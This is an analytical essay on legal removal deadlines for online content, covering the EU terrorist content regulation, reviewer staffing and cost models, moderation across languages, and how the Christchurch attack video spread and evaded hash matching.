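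These are small numbers for a large platform. Even if one company had received every order in the EU, it would have had fewer than three a day, whereas Twitter alone had received complaints about well over a thousand items a day under Germany's law. The one-hour rule is therefore hard to follow because there is so little time for each order and someone must be available at every hour of the year in case one arrives, not because of a backlog.

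Providers removed the content in 92% of cases where an authority had issued an order, according to data up to April 2025. The reported figure doesn't separate removals made within the hour from later ones. Officials told FRA that providers mostly met the limit, but they also recalled delays of between 15 minutes and a couple of days. The remaining 8% may be due more to unresponsive companies than to slow ones, since officials described providers outside the EU that had never appointed a legal representative and were hard to reach.

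### What providers do with the hour

For its report, FRA interviewed 62 people in the second half of 2024. They were staff of the authorities, staff of hosting providers, and experts from universities and civil society. Most of what is known about how providers respond to orders comes from these interviews. Several of the most relevant companies refused to take part, so providers were the smallest group, and FRA does not present the results as representative. Many interviewees also had little experience with orders, the first of which dated only from 2023.

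One company told the agency that it always takes the content down before reviewing it. Another said it would simply remove the content within minutes. A third had not yet received an order but expected to trust the authority's assessment, as it does with government requests in general.

Staff at some large providers said that they try to assess the content before acting, but that an hour makes this difficult. One of these providers often needs to ask the authority for its reasoning, especially when the material doesn't look like terrorist content, but usually has to remove the material before it can ask. The regulation never intended providers to second-guess an order within the hour; it requires them to remove the content first. The arrangement therefore depends on someone checking afterwards, and smaller companies in particular may lack the expertise or the will to do so. An employee of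 one small provider said that the threat of a fine makes such companies prefer to be "better safe than sorry".

Experts from universities and civil society told FRA that authorities sometimes gather material and then flag many items together, which leaves the provider one hour for the whole batch. A reviewer who has to check ten videos in that hour has six minutes for each. The practice also weakens the case for the deadline, because material that an authority can hold until the batch is complete is presumably not so urgent.

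Some officials seem to share this doubt. They told FRA that they consider a delay of up to 24 hours acceptable, and the agency concluded that the authorities don't see every item as urgent enough for the one-hour rule. All groups of interviewees accepted that footage of an attack needs to be removed quickly when it is spreading, as it was after Christchurch. They disagreed over whether an old propaganda magazine on a little-used file host needs to be removed as quickly.

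Small companies worry most about having staff available when an order arrives. Interviewees who work at small providers, or who train them, said only large companies can keep staff on duty around the clock. A start-up may have two employees, both asleep in another time zone when the order comes. One provider thought start-ups were very unlikely to meet any deadline under 24 hours. Some officials responded that size is not decisive, because many small providers take the rule very seriously and some large platforms have surprisingly small or unprepared teams.

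The missing review matters more if orders are often wrong. Interviews cannot provide an error rate, but they do show where mistakes are most likely. About 84% of the orders sent through PERCI up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and 13% concerned right-wing extremist content. Much of the jihadist material is in Arabic, where a phrase's meaning can change with dialect and context, and officials said that translation tools are of limited use. Posts about current conflicts are also hard to judge. Several interviewees said that orders increased after the attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and that most of these orders concerned pro-Palestinian content. A wrong order is therefore more likely to affect Muslims and Arabic speakers than other users.

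FRA suggested letting providers contest an order before removing the content if they have a well-founded concern that it is not terrorist content. This would restore some human judgment before a mistaken removal could happen. An uncooperative provider could also use the exception to keep a violent video online during the dispute, so the exception would need a strict test and probably a short deadline.

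### Referrals that are hard to refuse

Authorities sent about 56 referrals for every removal order. Most member states still prefer referrals, and many use orders only for urgent cases or for providers that ignore referrals. Officials told FRA that a referral takes less work because it needs no formal statement of reasons and, in some countries, avoids consultation with other bodies. Referrals can also cover more content, because the material only has to break the provider's terms of service. Providers usually respond to referrals within 24 hours.

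The law lets providers decide whether to act on a referral, but a provider that rejects one may receive an order for the same item, and two final orders could lead to a finding that it is exposed to terrorist content. Several officials considered this an advantage, and one thought the regulation's purpose was to get providers used to removing content at the referral stage. A critic from civil society called it voluntary cooperation with "the big stick being waved". The officials and the critic agree that providers have become more responsive to referrals since the regulation came into force. Other causes may have contributed, including the companies' greater awareness of terrorist content.

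Providers can be more responsive and still review referrals carefully. Experienced staff can use the 24 hours to read a referral properly, which they can't do in the time an order allows, and half of the company employees in the study preferred referrals. Less careful review is a greater risk at companies without specialists, which may assume that the police have already checked the material. Interviewees also noted that companies tend to put all law enforcement requests through a fast channel, where a referral gets less attention than one would expect for a voluntary request.

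A British case not covered by the regulation illustrates the risk. London's Metropolitan Police referred drill rap music to Meta, believing it contained threats of violence, and Meta removed it. In 2022 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removals. The Board found too little evidence of a credible threat and thought the music's artistic nature deserved more weight.

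The regulation's safeguards don't apply to referrals. No second authority checks them, and an uploader who loses content after a referral can use only the platform's ordinary complaint procedure. Authorities don't have to include referrals in their annual reports, although Germany does so voluntarily. The public therefore has the least information about referrals, even though authorities use them more than any other method.

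### Removing more to avoid a finding of exposure

A provider can lower its risk of receiving orders by removing doubtful content before any authority notices it. FRA concluded that the prospect of a finding of exposure increases the risk of over-removal. Deleting one borderline post has almost no effect on the provider, while a finding brings regular reporting, official supervision and possibly expensive new tools.

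The regulation's effect on automation may be large, but there is little evidence for it. Civil society experts and some officials told FRA that the regulation had been an important reason companies paid more attention to terrorist content and, as one result, used more software. One official considered this pressure useful because providers learn to protect themselves. However, few people in the study had direct experience of specific measures, and staff at providers said that a person generally assesses what the software flags before it is removed. FRA doubted whether this review is always thorough, given the time pressure on moderators and the shortage of people who know the relevant languages.

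This kind of over-removal would not appear in any of the official counts. If a platform deletes 10,000 extra posts under its own rules to avoid two orders, the authorities' statistics show two fewer orders but not the extra deletions.

### A calmer picture from the Netherlands

Evidence from the Netherlands gives less cause for alarm. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online*, published in July 2026, examined how effectively and efficiently the law works in practice. The consultancy Ecorys carried it out for WODC, the Dutch government's research and data centre. The Dutch authority reportedly issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and providers obeyed nearly all of them in time. The evaluators reportedly found no sign of structural over-removal.

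The high success rate of the Dutch orders is some evidence against the more pessimistic reading of FRA's interviews, since many more orders should have failed if an hour were too short for most providers. But providers can obey an order on time without reviewing the content, so a high success rate is what one would expect if they remove content before reviewing it. The finding on over-removal is also weaker than it seems, because there were reportedly no appeals or court rulings that could have exposed wrongful orders.

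In the Netherlands, the delays reportedly arose mainly within the authority, whose staff did much of their work by hand, and the evaluators recommended that it use automated detection. An authority that finds material faster could shorten the time a video stays online by days, whereas cutting the provider's hour to half an hour would save 30 minutes. It could also send many more orders. Providers can cope with the hour at present partly because they receive few orders, and the number is low partly because officials take so long to find and assess each item.

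The rule may still change. Earlier in 2026, the European Commission (2026) said it would consider revising the regulation based on the evaluation.

### India: three hours for a much wider range of content

The rules under India's Information Technology Act use the same type of deadline for far more than terrorism. In February 2026 the government cut the time for carrying out a court order or government notification from 36 hours to three. The grounds for removal include national security, incitement, public order, decency, defamation and contempt of court.

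Digital-rights groups objected that India's three-hour deadline leaves too little time for a person to examine a demand, and that platforms will turn to automatic removal. The EU's experience supports the first claim better than the second, because a platform needs someone on duty to carry out an order for a specific item, but doesn't need a classifier. Examining a demand first is harder in India than in Europe, even with two more hours, because defamation and public order cases depend on facts and context that rarely matter for a propaganda video from a known terrorist group. The government can also have an interest in the outcome. If it sends a notification about a post accusing a minister of corruption, the platform has three hours to decide whether to keep the post up and risk losing its protection from liability.

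## Why a short deadline leaves no room for complete human review

Unlike removal orders, notices from users arrive in large numbers and leave the legal judgment to the platform. Whether people can review every notice before a deadline depends largely on the number of notices, the time each review takes, and the number of reviewers.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

The number of reviewers a platform needs on shift equals the number of items that arrive per hour multiplied by the hours each item takes. For example, if a platform receives 10,000 notices an hour and a reviewer needs three minutes, or a twentieth of an hour, to decide each one, it needs 500 reviewers on shift. These figures are illustrative, and 10,000 an hour is far more than platforms report for legal notices.

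This calculation does not depend on the deadline. With 400 reviewers, the platform would fall behind by 2,000 notices an hour and would eventually miss any deadline, even one of seven days. With 500, it could meet a one-hour deadline if notices arrived at a perfectly even rate. In practice, notices arrive in bursts, and the deadline limits how long the resulting backlog can wait.

Suppose the rate rises to 40,000 notices an hour for six hours, perhaps after a terrorist attack. If reviewers take the 240,000 notices in order of arrival, they have the six hours of the burst plus the length of one deadline to finish them. For a burst of B hours at b notices an hour, with a deadline of D hours, the team therefore has to handle at least B × b / (B + D) notices an hour, or the ordinary rate if that is higher.

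A 24-hour limit gives the team 30 hours to review the 240,000 notices, or 8,000 an hour. That is less than the ordinary 10,000 an hour, so 500 reviewers are still enough. A one-hour limit gives the team seven hours, so the platform needs about 1,714 reviewers.

| Deadline | Notices the team must handle per hour | Reviewers on shift |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours or longer | 10,000 (the ordinary rate) | 500 |
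| 12 hours | 13,333 | 667 |
| 3 hours | 26,667 | 1,333 |
| 1 hour | 34,286 | 1,714 |

In this example, a limit of 18 hours or more requires no extra staff. Below 18 hours, the number of reviewers needed rises quickly. At one hour, it is close to the 2,000 who could decide every notice the moment it came in. Most of the extra reviewers would have no notices to review outside the burst.

With 500 reviewers, the platform can meet the 24-hour deadline after one burst, but a second burst of the same size would make it miss the deadline. The first burst leaves a backlog of 180,000 notices. Because 500 reviewers can only keep up with new arrivals, the backlog never shrinks and every later notice waits 18 hours. A second burst would double that wait to 36 hours. With 550 reviewers, the platform would clear the first backlog in just over a week.

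Bursts can also be easier to review than the formula suggests, because many people report the same thing. According to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), TikTok received 231,711 reports of illegal content in the EU in the second half of 2024, covering 122,913 different items, or nearly two reports per item. One decision can settle every report about an item. If a burst consists mostly of copies of one video, hash matching can group them so a person judges the video only once. Thousands of different posts about the same event would still need separate decisions.

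### What platforms report about speed and volume

Few figures exist for how long a reviewer spends on one item. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which moderators at large platforms handled 600 to 800 items a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour shift. At that rate, the imaginary platform would need only 100 to 133 reviewers for its ordinary 10,000 notices an hour. But 40 seconds, while plausible for checking a post against a company rule, is very short for deciding whether it is defamatory under Austrian law.

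Platforms actually receive far fewer than 10,000 legal notices an hour. TikTok's 122,913 items averaged about 28 an hour. At three minutes each, two people on shift could handle them. Even at half an hour each, 14 people on shift would be enough, and covering every hour of the week would take about 58 full-time employees. TikTok had 5,807 moderators for the EU at the time.

The same holds for other large platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares two official sets of figures for the second half of 2025: the platforms' own reports and the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube reported 418,761 actions that followed users' notices, or about 95 an hour. The two sources often differ widely. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions, while the database contains 1,755,538 for Snapchat. Even the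 larger number averages about 400 an hour, which 20 reviewers on shift could handle at three minutes each. The true workload is higher because these figures leave out notices that the platform rejected, but it would have to be many times higher to require thousands of reviewers.

Even with loads this small, platforms take hours to respond. TikTok put its response time in 2024 at "under seven hours". The trade publication Social Media Today gives a median of 3.05 hours for hate speech reports in the second half of 2025, and says that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of all content flagged by users within 24 hours. At least half of the hate speech reports would therefore have missed a one-hour limit. X is slower still with official orders. Its *DSA Transparency Report* lists 14 removal orders from EU countries over six months, with median handling times of between 5.7 and 46.8 hours depending on the country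 and the type of content. X had 1,275 moderators, so the number of orders does not explain the delays.

Most of this waiting probably happens because the right person is not available or nobody has marked the case as urgent. A platform could shorten the wait considerably by giving legal notices priority. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions, found that automated moderation was associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation often with longer delays. Software's greater speed must explain some of that gap, but platforms also tend to leave harder cases to people, so the comparison exaggerates how much time software would save on the same post.

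### The cost of being available at every hour

To meet a one-hour limit, a small provider has to keep one moderator on duty for all 168 hours of the week, however few notices it receives. With a 40-hour working week, that takes 168/40 = 4.2 full-time people, before allowing for holidays and illness. At 20 dollars an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues assume for English-language moderators, this coverage costs about $175,000 a year in wages alone. If the provider receives one order a month, it pays about $14,600 in wages per order.

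A longer deadline reduces this cost far more than a lower volume would. With a 24-hour limit, somebody only has to check the inbox once a day, including weekends, and can do other work the rest of the time. Even staffing a full eight-hour shift every day takes no more than 1.4 full-time people. A small company can also meet a one-hour limit without a night shift if employees take turns being on call. That may be enough for an EU order, but it is much less suitable if the person on call has to decide whether a post is illegal.

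Large platforms already have people working at all hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock requires no extra hiring. The difficulty is keeping enough reviewers on every shift to handle a burst, because nobody knows when one will come. The platform in the example has to employ 2,100 people to keep 500 reviewers on shift around the clock, and about 7,200 to keep 1,714 on shift.

### Small languages

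Reviewers must be able to read a post to judge it, so each language needs reviewers who can read it. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, compiles the number of reviewers per language from reports published between December 2024 and February 2025.

| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
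| French | 630 | 509 | 276 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 |
| Swedish | 78 | 72 | 29 |
| Slovenian | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Maltese | 1 | None listed | None listed |

Meta's four Latvian reviewers are slightly too few to keep one person on duty at all hours, and they also have to handle everything else in Latvian on Facebook and Instagram. Its single Maltese reviewer is away for at least 128 hours a week. If a Maltese notice arrived on a Friday evening, Meta would miss even a 24-hour limit unless somebody came in at the weekend. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024.

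X has the widest gaps. Of its 1,275 moderators, 1,117 work primarily in English. The company lists one person for Polish, one for Greek and nobody for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Swedish and Romanian. On smaller platforms in general, millions of EU users have no moderator for their national language, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*.

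The counts are rough. Trujillo and colleagues note that a person who reads several languages may be counted more than once, and that Meta's Spanish and Portuguese reviewers also work on content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no assigned language in late 2025 but didn't explain what they do. Its earlier report, as summarised by INACH, says such reviewers mainly handle images and other material that needs no reading. Some of the table is also out of date. TikTok's EU workforce fell from 6,354 to 3,738 in the two years to the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today.

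A platform that wanted one reviewer on duty at all hours in every official EU language would need about 100 people (24 languages × 4.2 reviewers each), however few notices it received. With one daily shift per language, which is enough to meet a 24-hour limit at low volumes, it would need about 34. Either number is small for Meta, but 100 is more than many hosting companies employ in total. Machine translation can fill part of the gap, but its errors are most likely to change the decision on posts such as slurs or threats in a local dialect.

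### Cases that take longer than the deadline

More staff cannot speed up decisions on some legal questions. At X, if a reported post breaks no company rule and isn't manifestly illegal, the reviewer can ask for a second or third opinion. A harder case goes to specialists in policy or legal requests, and if they can't decide, to the company's own lawyers. Each step has to wait for the previous one to finish, and every handover may involve waiting for someone in another time zone.

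Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, objects that Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed platforms more than seven days to resolve disputed facts but not to make a legal assessment. A platform therefore had only a week to decide even a hard legal question, unless it referred the case to an outside body.

Reviewers also disagree. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was lowest for Spanish, at 0.36. The annotators were applying a detailed guide to Twitter's own policy, and a criminal statute is unlikely to be easier to apply. Because of this disagreement, the researchers assumed three independent reviewers per tweet when they calculated staffing needs. Doing the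 same in the earlier example would raise the number of reviewers from 500 to 1,500. A platform facing a short deadline will be tempted to use only one reviewer per post, which still counts as human review.

### Impossible, or only expensive

Critics often call complete human review "infeasible" without saying whether they mean that no platform could do it or that a platform would rather not pay for it. In the strict sense, it is infeasible if people could not decide every case before the deadline even with the largest workforce the platform could reasonably have hired in advance.

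Large, unexpected bursts of different posts meet that definition. A platform can prepare for a burst of a given size, but it cannot hire and train reviewers in the hours after a larger one begins. The shorter the deadline, the smaller the burst that overwhelms a given team. Legally difficult cases also meet the definition when the necessary steps take longer than the deadline. This happens often under a one-hour or three-hour limit, sometimes under a 24-hour limit, and rarely under a one-week limit. It never happens if the platform only has to carry out an authority's decision.

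Companies can avoid some gaps in rare-language review but not others. Meta could easily afford five Maltese reviewers, so its lack of them is a choice. A file host with ten employees and users in 60 countries cannot review content in every language within an hour. No company can have reviewers ready for every dialect that a conflict may suddenly bring into its queue.

For ordinary notices in widely spoken languages, calling human review "infeasible" means only that it costs money, and not necessarily very much. The same is true of much automated removal that no legal deadline requires. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. Checking those 98 million removals would have taken about 940 people at 100 items an hour, or about 4,700 people at three minutes an item, which is somewhat more than TikTok's entire moderation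 staff for the EU. A company of that size could afford either workforce, although harmful videos would stay up longer if they had to wait for a reviewer.

Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hate speech on Twitter. They drew representative samples of tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. They then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review those at the top. With three reviewers per tweet, Twitter would have needed about 21,700 reviewer positions to prevent 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, at a cost of 7.9% of its annual revenue. With one reviewer per tweet, the cost falls to 2.6%. For German alone, three reviewers per tweet would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the maximum fine under the German Act. The researchers conclude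 that the persistence of hate speech reflects how companies allocate resources, not technical limits.

That conclusion is sound for average volumes, the only case the simulation covers. The simulation assumes that reviewers reach each selected tweet shortly after it appears, and it compares a day's tweets with a day's reviewing capacity. It does not account for surges, which make a short deadline difficult because half of a day's work may arrive in two hours. The simulation also relies on software to choose which tweets people see. To have a person read every tweet in the eight languages, about 98 million a day, Twitter would have needed about 122,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

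The Counter Extremism Project's *NetzDG 2.0* (2020) estimated that users uploaded 500,000 hours of video to YouTube each day. Watching it all once would have taken about 87,500 full-time employees. The organisation concluded that the German Act could achieve its goals only if platforms combined proactive technology with moderators. The estimate is a good argument that nobody can search a large platform by hand, with or without a deadline, but the Act did not require such a search.

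### What a platform does when time runs out

Suppose the deadline for a notice is about to expire and nobody has looked at the post. The platform can leave it up or take it down. Let p be the chance that the post is illegal, F the cost to the platform of leaving an illegal post up, and c the cost of removing a lawful one. Leaving the post up costs p × F on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × c, so removal costs less when p is greater than c/(c + F).

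If F is 100 and c is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. A platform with these costs would remove an unreviewed post even if it had a 94% chance of being lawful. At the threshold, it removes 20 lawful posts for every illegal one. Harm to the post's author and potential readers is not part of c unless it costs the platform money.

A platform can easily apply such a threshold automatically by using a classifier's score as an estimate of p. With the software that Tonneau and colleagues tested, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all hateful tweets, which helps in deciding what people should review first. But only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so even in that top group only about one tweet in 22 was hateful. A platform with the costs above would be almost indifferent between leaving the whole group up and deleting all of it. Posts that users have complained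 about are more likely to be illegal than the tweets in that group, which makes deleting them without review more attractive. Newer models can probably separate hateful posts from others better than the software in the study, most of which dates from 2024 or earlier. With a more accurate score, the same threshold would lead to fewer wrongful removals.

The model also shows why a longer deadline may not be enough to bring about human review. If p is 20% in the same example, a platform that removes the post without reviewing it loses 4 on average (80% of 5). A review is therefore worth at most 4 to the platform, even if it has a week to do one. A three-minute review at $20 an hour costs $1, so at that value of p it is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal costs the platform more than $1.25. A short deadline leaves no time for review, but a platform that loses almost nothing by removing lawful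 posts has little reason to review posts even when it has time.

### How realistic the model is

The weakest assumption is that each illegal post left up carries its own penalty. Under the German and EU rules, the large fines are for systematic failure, so a single mistake may cost a company nothing, and F becomes substantial only as mistakes accumulate. Alkiviadou thinks fines still push companies towards removal, but the high rejection rates in Germany suggest that F was fairly low there.

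In another sign of this, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than those in languages not covered by a comparable law. They suggest this may be because the authorities' fines had been for faulty reporting and procedures, such as the €2 million that Facebook had to pay in 2019 for an incomplete transparency report. Since the study does not record which tweets users complained about, the finding is better evidence about the law's general deterrent effect than about how Twitter handled its queue of complaints.

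Voluntary targets put even less pressure on any one decision. Under the revised EU code of conduct on hate speech, companies commit to reviewing at least 50% of notices within 24 hours and to making their best efforts to reach 67%. A company can meet both targets and still take as long as it needs on the hardest third of its notices. Such targets are perhaps the simplest way to keep a time limit without forcing hasty decisions, although a company could also neglect the cases that matter most.

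American law on intimate images is closer to the model, because each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Even with a 1% chance of the maximum penalty, F is about $530. If a wrongful removal costs the platform $5, the threshold falls below 1%.

The cost of a wrongful removal, c, varies widely between posts. Deleting one post by a user with 12 followers costs a platform almost nothing. Deleting a popular creator's video can lose it advertising revenue and perhaps the creator. If c rises to 25 while F stays at 100, the threshold is 20%, and if c equals F, it is 50%. Divisive posts often attract the most engagement, as Tonneau and colleagues note, so a platform has a commercial reason to leave up some posts that it would otherwise remove to meet a deadline. Under the model, over-removal should therefore affect ordinary users more than prominent ones.

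Appeals can push c in either direction. They make wrongful removal more expensive because platforms must pay to process them. They also make it cheaper because a platform can remove first and correct its mistakes later, and only for users who complain. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, but they reviewed only a little over 1,800 cases involving major platforms in the period it covers. Neither percentage is an error rate for removals in general, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Nearly all of the decisions also concerned the platforms' own rules, with no legal deadline. Still, platforms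 have reversed some 50 million decisions, so correcting decisions afterwards is already a routine part of moderation, and most platforms can evidently afford it.

The model also leaves out a third choice, blocking the post temporarily and reviewing it after the deadline. The German Act and the EU regulation both accept blocking as an alternative to deletion, so hiding the post meets the time limit. Suppose that hiding a lawful post for a day costs the platform 1 and the later review also costs 1. At p = 20%, the average cost is 1.8, compared with 4 for permanent removal. Showing the post to fewer people would not be enough, because the content remains accessible. According to INACH, Facebook did this with 65,115 items of hate speech in one reporting period.

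Temporary blocking is probably the best a platform can do with a difficult post and an hour to decide. It still harms the user, slightly if the post is a holiday video and seriously if it is a report on tomorrow's election. The block is also temporary only if the platform later reviews the post. Hiding the post meets the deadline, so unless the law sets a second one for the review, the post can wait in the queue for months.

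## The Christchurch attack and the move to removal before any complaint

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the police, so it would have met even a one-hour deadline counted from an official order. By then other people had copied the video, and Facebook spent the next day trying to stop the copies, most of which nobody had reported.

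### One broadcast, 1.5 million copies

Most of the published numbers come from Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* and Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, two statements that Facebook executives published within a week of the attack. The live broadcast lasted 17 minutes and drew fewer than 200 views. No viewer reported it while it was live, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. For broadcasts that had recently ended, Facebook fast-tracked only reports of suicide. This user chose another reason, so the report went through a slower procedure. According to *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021), the video stayed online for nearly an hour before the police flagged it. It had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it.

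Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Rosen believes the wider circulation began there, because many later copies share details with that copy, such as a bookmarks toolbar visible in a screen recording. Television channels and news sites then broadcast the footage, and people recorded those broadcasts too.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attack video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload and took down the other 300,000 or so after they appeared. The copies came in more than 800 visually distinct variants.

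Spread evenly over the day, 1.5 million copies come to 62,500 an hour. At one minute per copy, Facebook would have needed about 1,040 reviewers on shift at all times for this video alone, or some 3,100 people working eight-hour shifts. That average load would have taken up a fifth of the company's roughly 15,000 reviewers, and the peak must have been higher. Even so, reviewers could perhaps have judged the copies if someone had sent the copies to them.

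Finding the copies by hand would have been impossible. Rosen mentions millions of live broadcasts a day, on top of ordinary uploads. To block a copy before anyone sees it, a platform has to check every upload, and only software can do that at this scale.

Facebook's figures suggest that its software caught about 80% of copies of the attack video at upload, but the figures count only those that Facebook eventually found. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* noted that Facebook had not disclosed how many people saw the copies that got through or how long these stayed up. A year later, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight copies that were still on Facebook and appeared to have been there since shortly after the attack.

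### How hash matching works, and how copies escape it

The simplest kind of fingerprint matches only exact copies. A program runs a file through a formula that produces a short string of characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and different files almost never do. But if somebody trims a second from a video or saves it again at lower quality, the string changes completely and the match fails.

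Platforms therefore also use perceptual fingerprints, which change only a little when the picture changes a little. A simple version for a single image works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits.
3. It compares this with a stored fingerprint and counts the positions in which the two differ. This count is the distance.
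4. If the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, say 10, it treats the images as the same.

A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three positions, and the software would still recognise it. For unrelated images, suppose that each digit independently has a 50% chance of matching. The average distance is then 32, and the chance of a distance of 10 or less is about one in 100 million. But the software compares every upload with the whole database, so with 400,000 stored fingerprints, about one unrelated upload in 250 would match something by accident. Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 would catch more altered copies, but about one unrelated upload in 11 would then match. Real systems use longer fingerprints to reduce false matches, but choosing a threshold still involves the same trade-off.

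For a video, the software can fingerprint frames at regular intervals and require enough of them to match. Cropping defeats this method because it moves every part of the picture into a different square. Filming a television with a phone adds a border, tilts the picture and changes its brightness, which all increase the distance between the fingerprints. Rosen describes a core group of users who edited the Christchurch video to evade detection, and many more who unintentionally made it harder to match by filming a screen and sending the clip to a friend.

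Facebook responded by adding audio matching, which was still experimental. An audio fingerprint can record which pitches are loudest from moment to moment, a pattern that changes little when someone films a screen. The fingerprint is less useful if a user mutes the clip, speeds it up or adds music. Some of the eight copies that the Tech Transparency Project found had added music, and at least one was sped up.

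When Facebook found a variant that had escaped detection, it could fingerprint that one too and block further copies. But a person or an automated system still had to find the first copy of each variant.

This kind of matching applies one human decision to many uploads. Facebook designated the attack as terrorism and banned the video in every context, even when people shared clips to raise awareness or as part of a news report. Without that ban, a person would have had to check why each user was posting the footage, because a match could show only that an upload contained it. The ban made automatic removal workable, but it also meant removing posts that condemned the attack or reported on it.

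### How classifiers work, and why none caught the broadcast

Only a classifier or a viewer could have detected the original broadcast, because hash matching requires an existing fingerprint and a new video has none.

Engineers train a classifier on many examples that people have labelled as banned or allowed. The classifier then gives each item a score, for example between 0 and 1, and a platform typically sets two thresholds. It automatically removes items that score above the higher threshold, sends those between the two to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up unless someone reports them.

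Suppose a platform scores a million videos, of which 1,000 break its rule on violence. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Banned videos at or above it | Lawful videos at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 3,000 |
| 0.50 | 950 | 30,000 |

If the software automatically removes videos that score 0.95 or higher and sends those scoring from 0.80 up to 0.95 to reviewers, it deletes 700 videos, 200 of them lawful. Reviewers receive 3,100 videos, 300 of them banned, and need 155 hours to check them at three minutes each. The remaining 200 banned videos score below 0.80, so nobody reviews them. Lowering the review threshold to 0.50 would uncover 150 of those but add more than 27,000 videos to the queue, or about 1,360 hours of work.

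If the reviewers cannot finish in time, the platform can lower the threshold for automatic removal to 0.80. This immediately removes the 300 banned videos in the queue, along with 2,800 lawful ones. A deadline can therefore change how much a platform removes even when the software and the rules stay the same.

Facebook's classifiers did not flag the Christchurch broadcast. Rosen explains that a system needs many thousands of examples to learn a type of content, and that such footage was too rare. The company had plenty of terrorist propaganda and graphic violence to train on, but the video was not similar enough to either. According to Bromell, Facebook's policy director for counter-terrorism reportedly told members of the US Congress that the video contained "not enough gore".

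A lower threshold might have caught it, but Rosen warned that the software could then flag thousands of streams of violent video games, which look much like footage from a gunman's camera. Reviewers busy with those might miss a real attack while there was still time to send help.

Some critics proposed delaying live broadcasts, as television stations do. Rosen replied that there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and that it would also slow users' reports and therefore the emergency response. Just Security added that authoritarian governments could demand that companies use the delay to silence dissidents. Facebook instead restricted access to live video from May 2019, so that users who broke its most serious rules even once could lose the feature for a set period, such as 30 days. This might stop some repeat offenders but not an attacker with no previous violations.

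### Voluntary promises and binding laws

On 15 May 2019, two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Governments and technology companies committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry, describes the Call as a set of voluntary commitments, which more than 50 countries and international organisations, along with ten technology companies, came to support.

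The companies promised "specific measures seeking to prevent the upload of terrorist and violent extremist content". This goes well beyond responding quickly to complaints, and a large platform probably could not do it without automated checks. The EU bars its member states from imposing general monitoring duties, but companies can still volunteer to do much the same thing. Governments could therefore use a public promise to obtain monitoring that some of them could not have required by law.

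Civil society groups objected to this part of the Call. In a statement summarised by Bromell, they asked for the exclusion of upload filters, which they considered incompatible with human rights. They also warned that filters destroy evidence. Prosecutors have used social media videos to investigate atrocities, and a video blocked at upload may never reach them. The groups did not want governments to hand the regulation of speech to private companies. Bromell considers the goal of complete elimination impossible to achieve without draconian censorship, but does not see this as a reason for governments to do nothing.

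Australia responded with a criminal law, the Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act, which its parliament passed on 4 April 2019, less than three weeks after the attack. The Act covers recordings and streams of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping, if the perpetrator or an accomplice made them. A hosting or content service that fails to remove such material "expeditiously" commits an offence. A company can be fined the greater of 10% of its annual turnover and 50,000 penalty units, then worth A$10.5 million. The Act makes exceptions, including for news reporting in the public interest.

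Unlike the German and EU laws, the Australian Act sets no removal deadline in hours. It is stricter in one respect, because recklessness is enough for the offence. Even if nobody has complained, a company can be liable if it knew of a substantial risk that its service was carrying the material and unjustifiably ignored that risk. A notice from Australia's online safety regulator makes prosecution easier, because a court then presumes that the company was reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Act does not expressly require companies to search for the material, but a company that knows copies of attack footage are spreading has a strong reason to do so.

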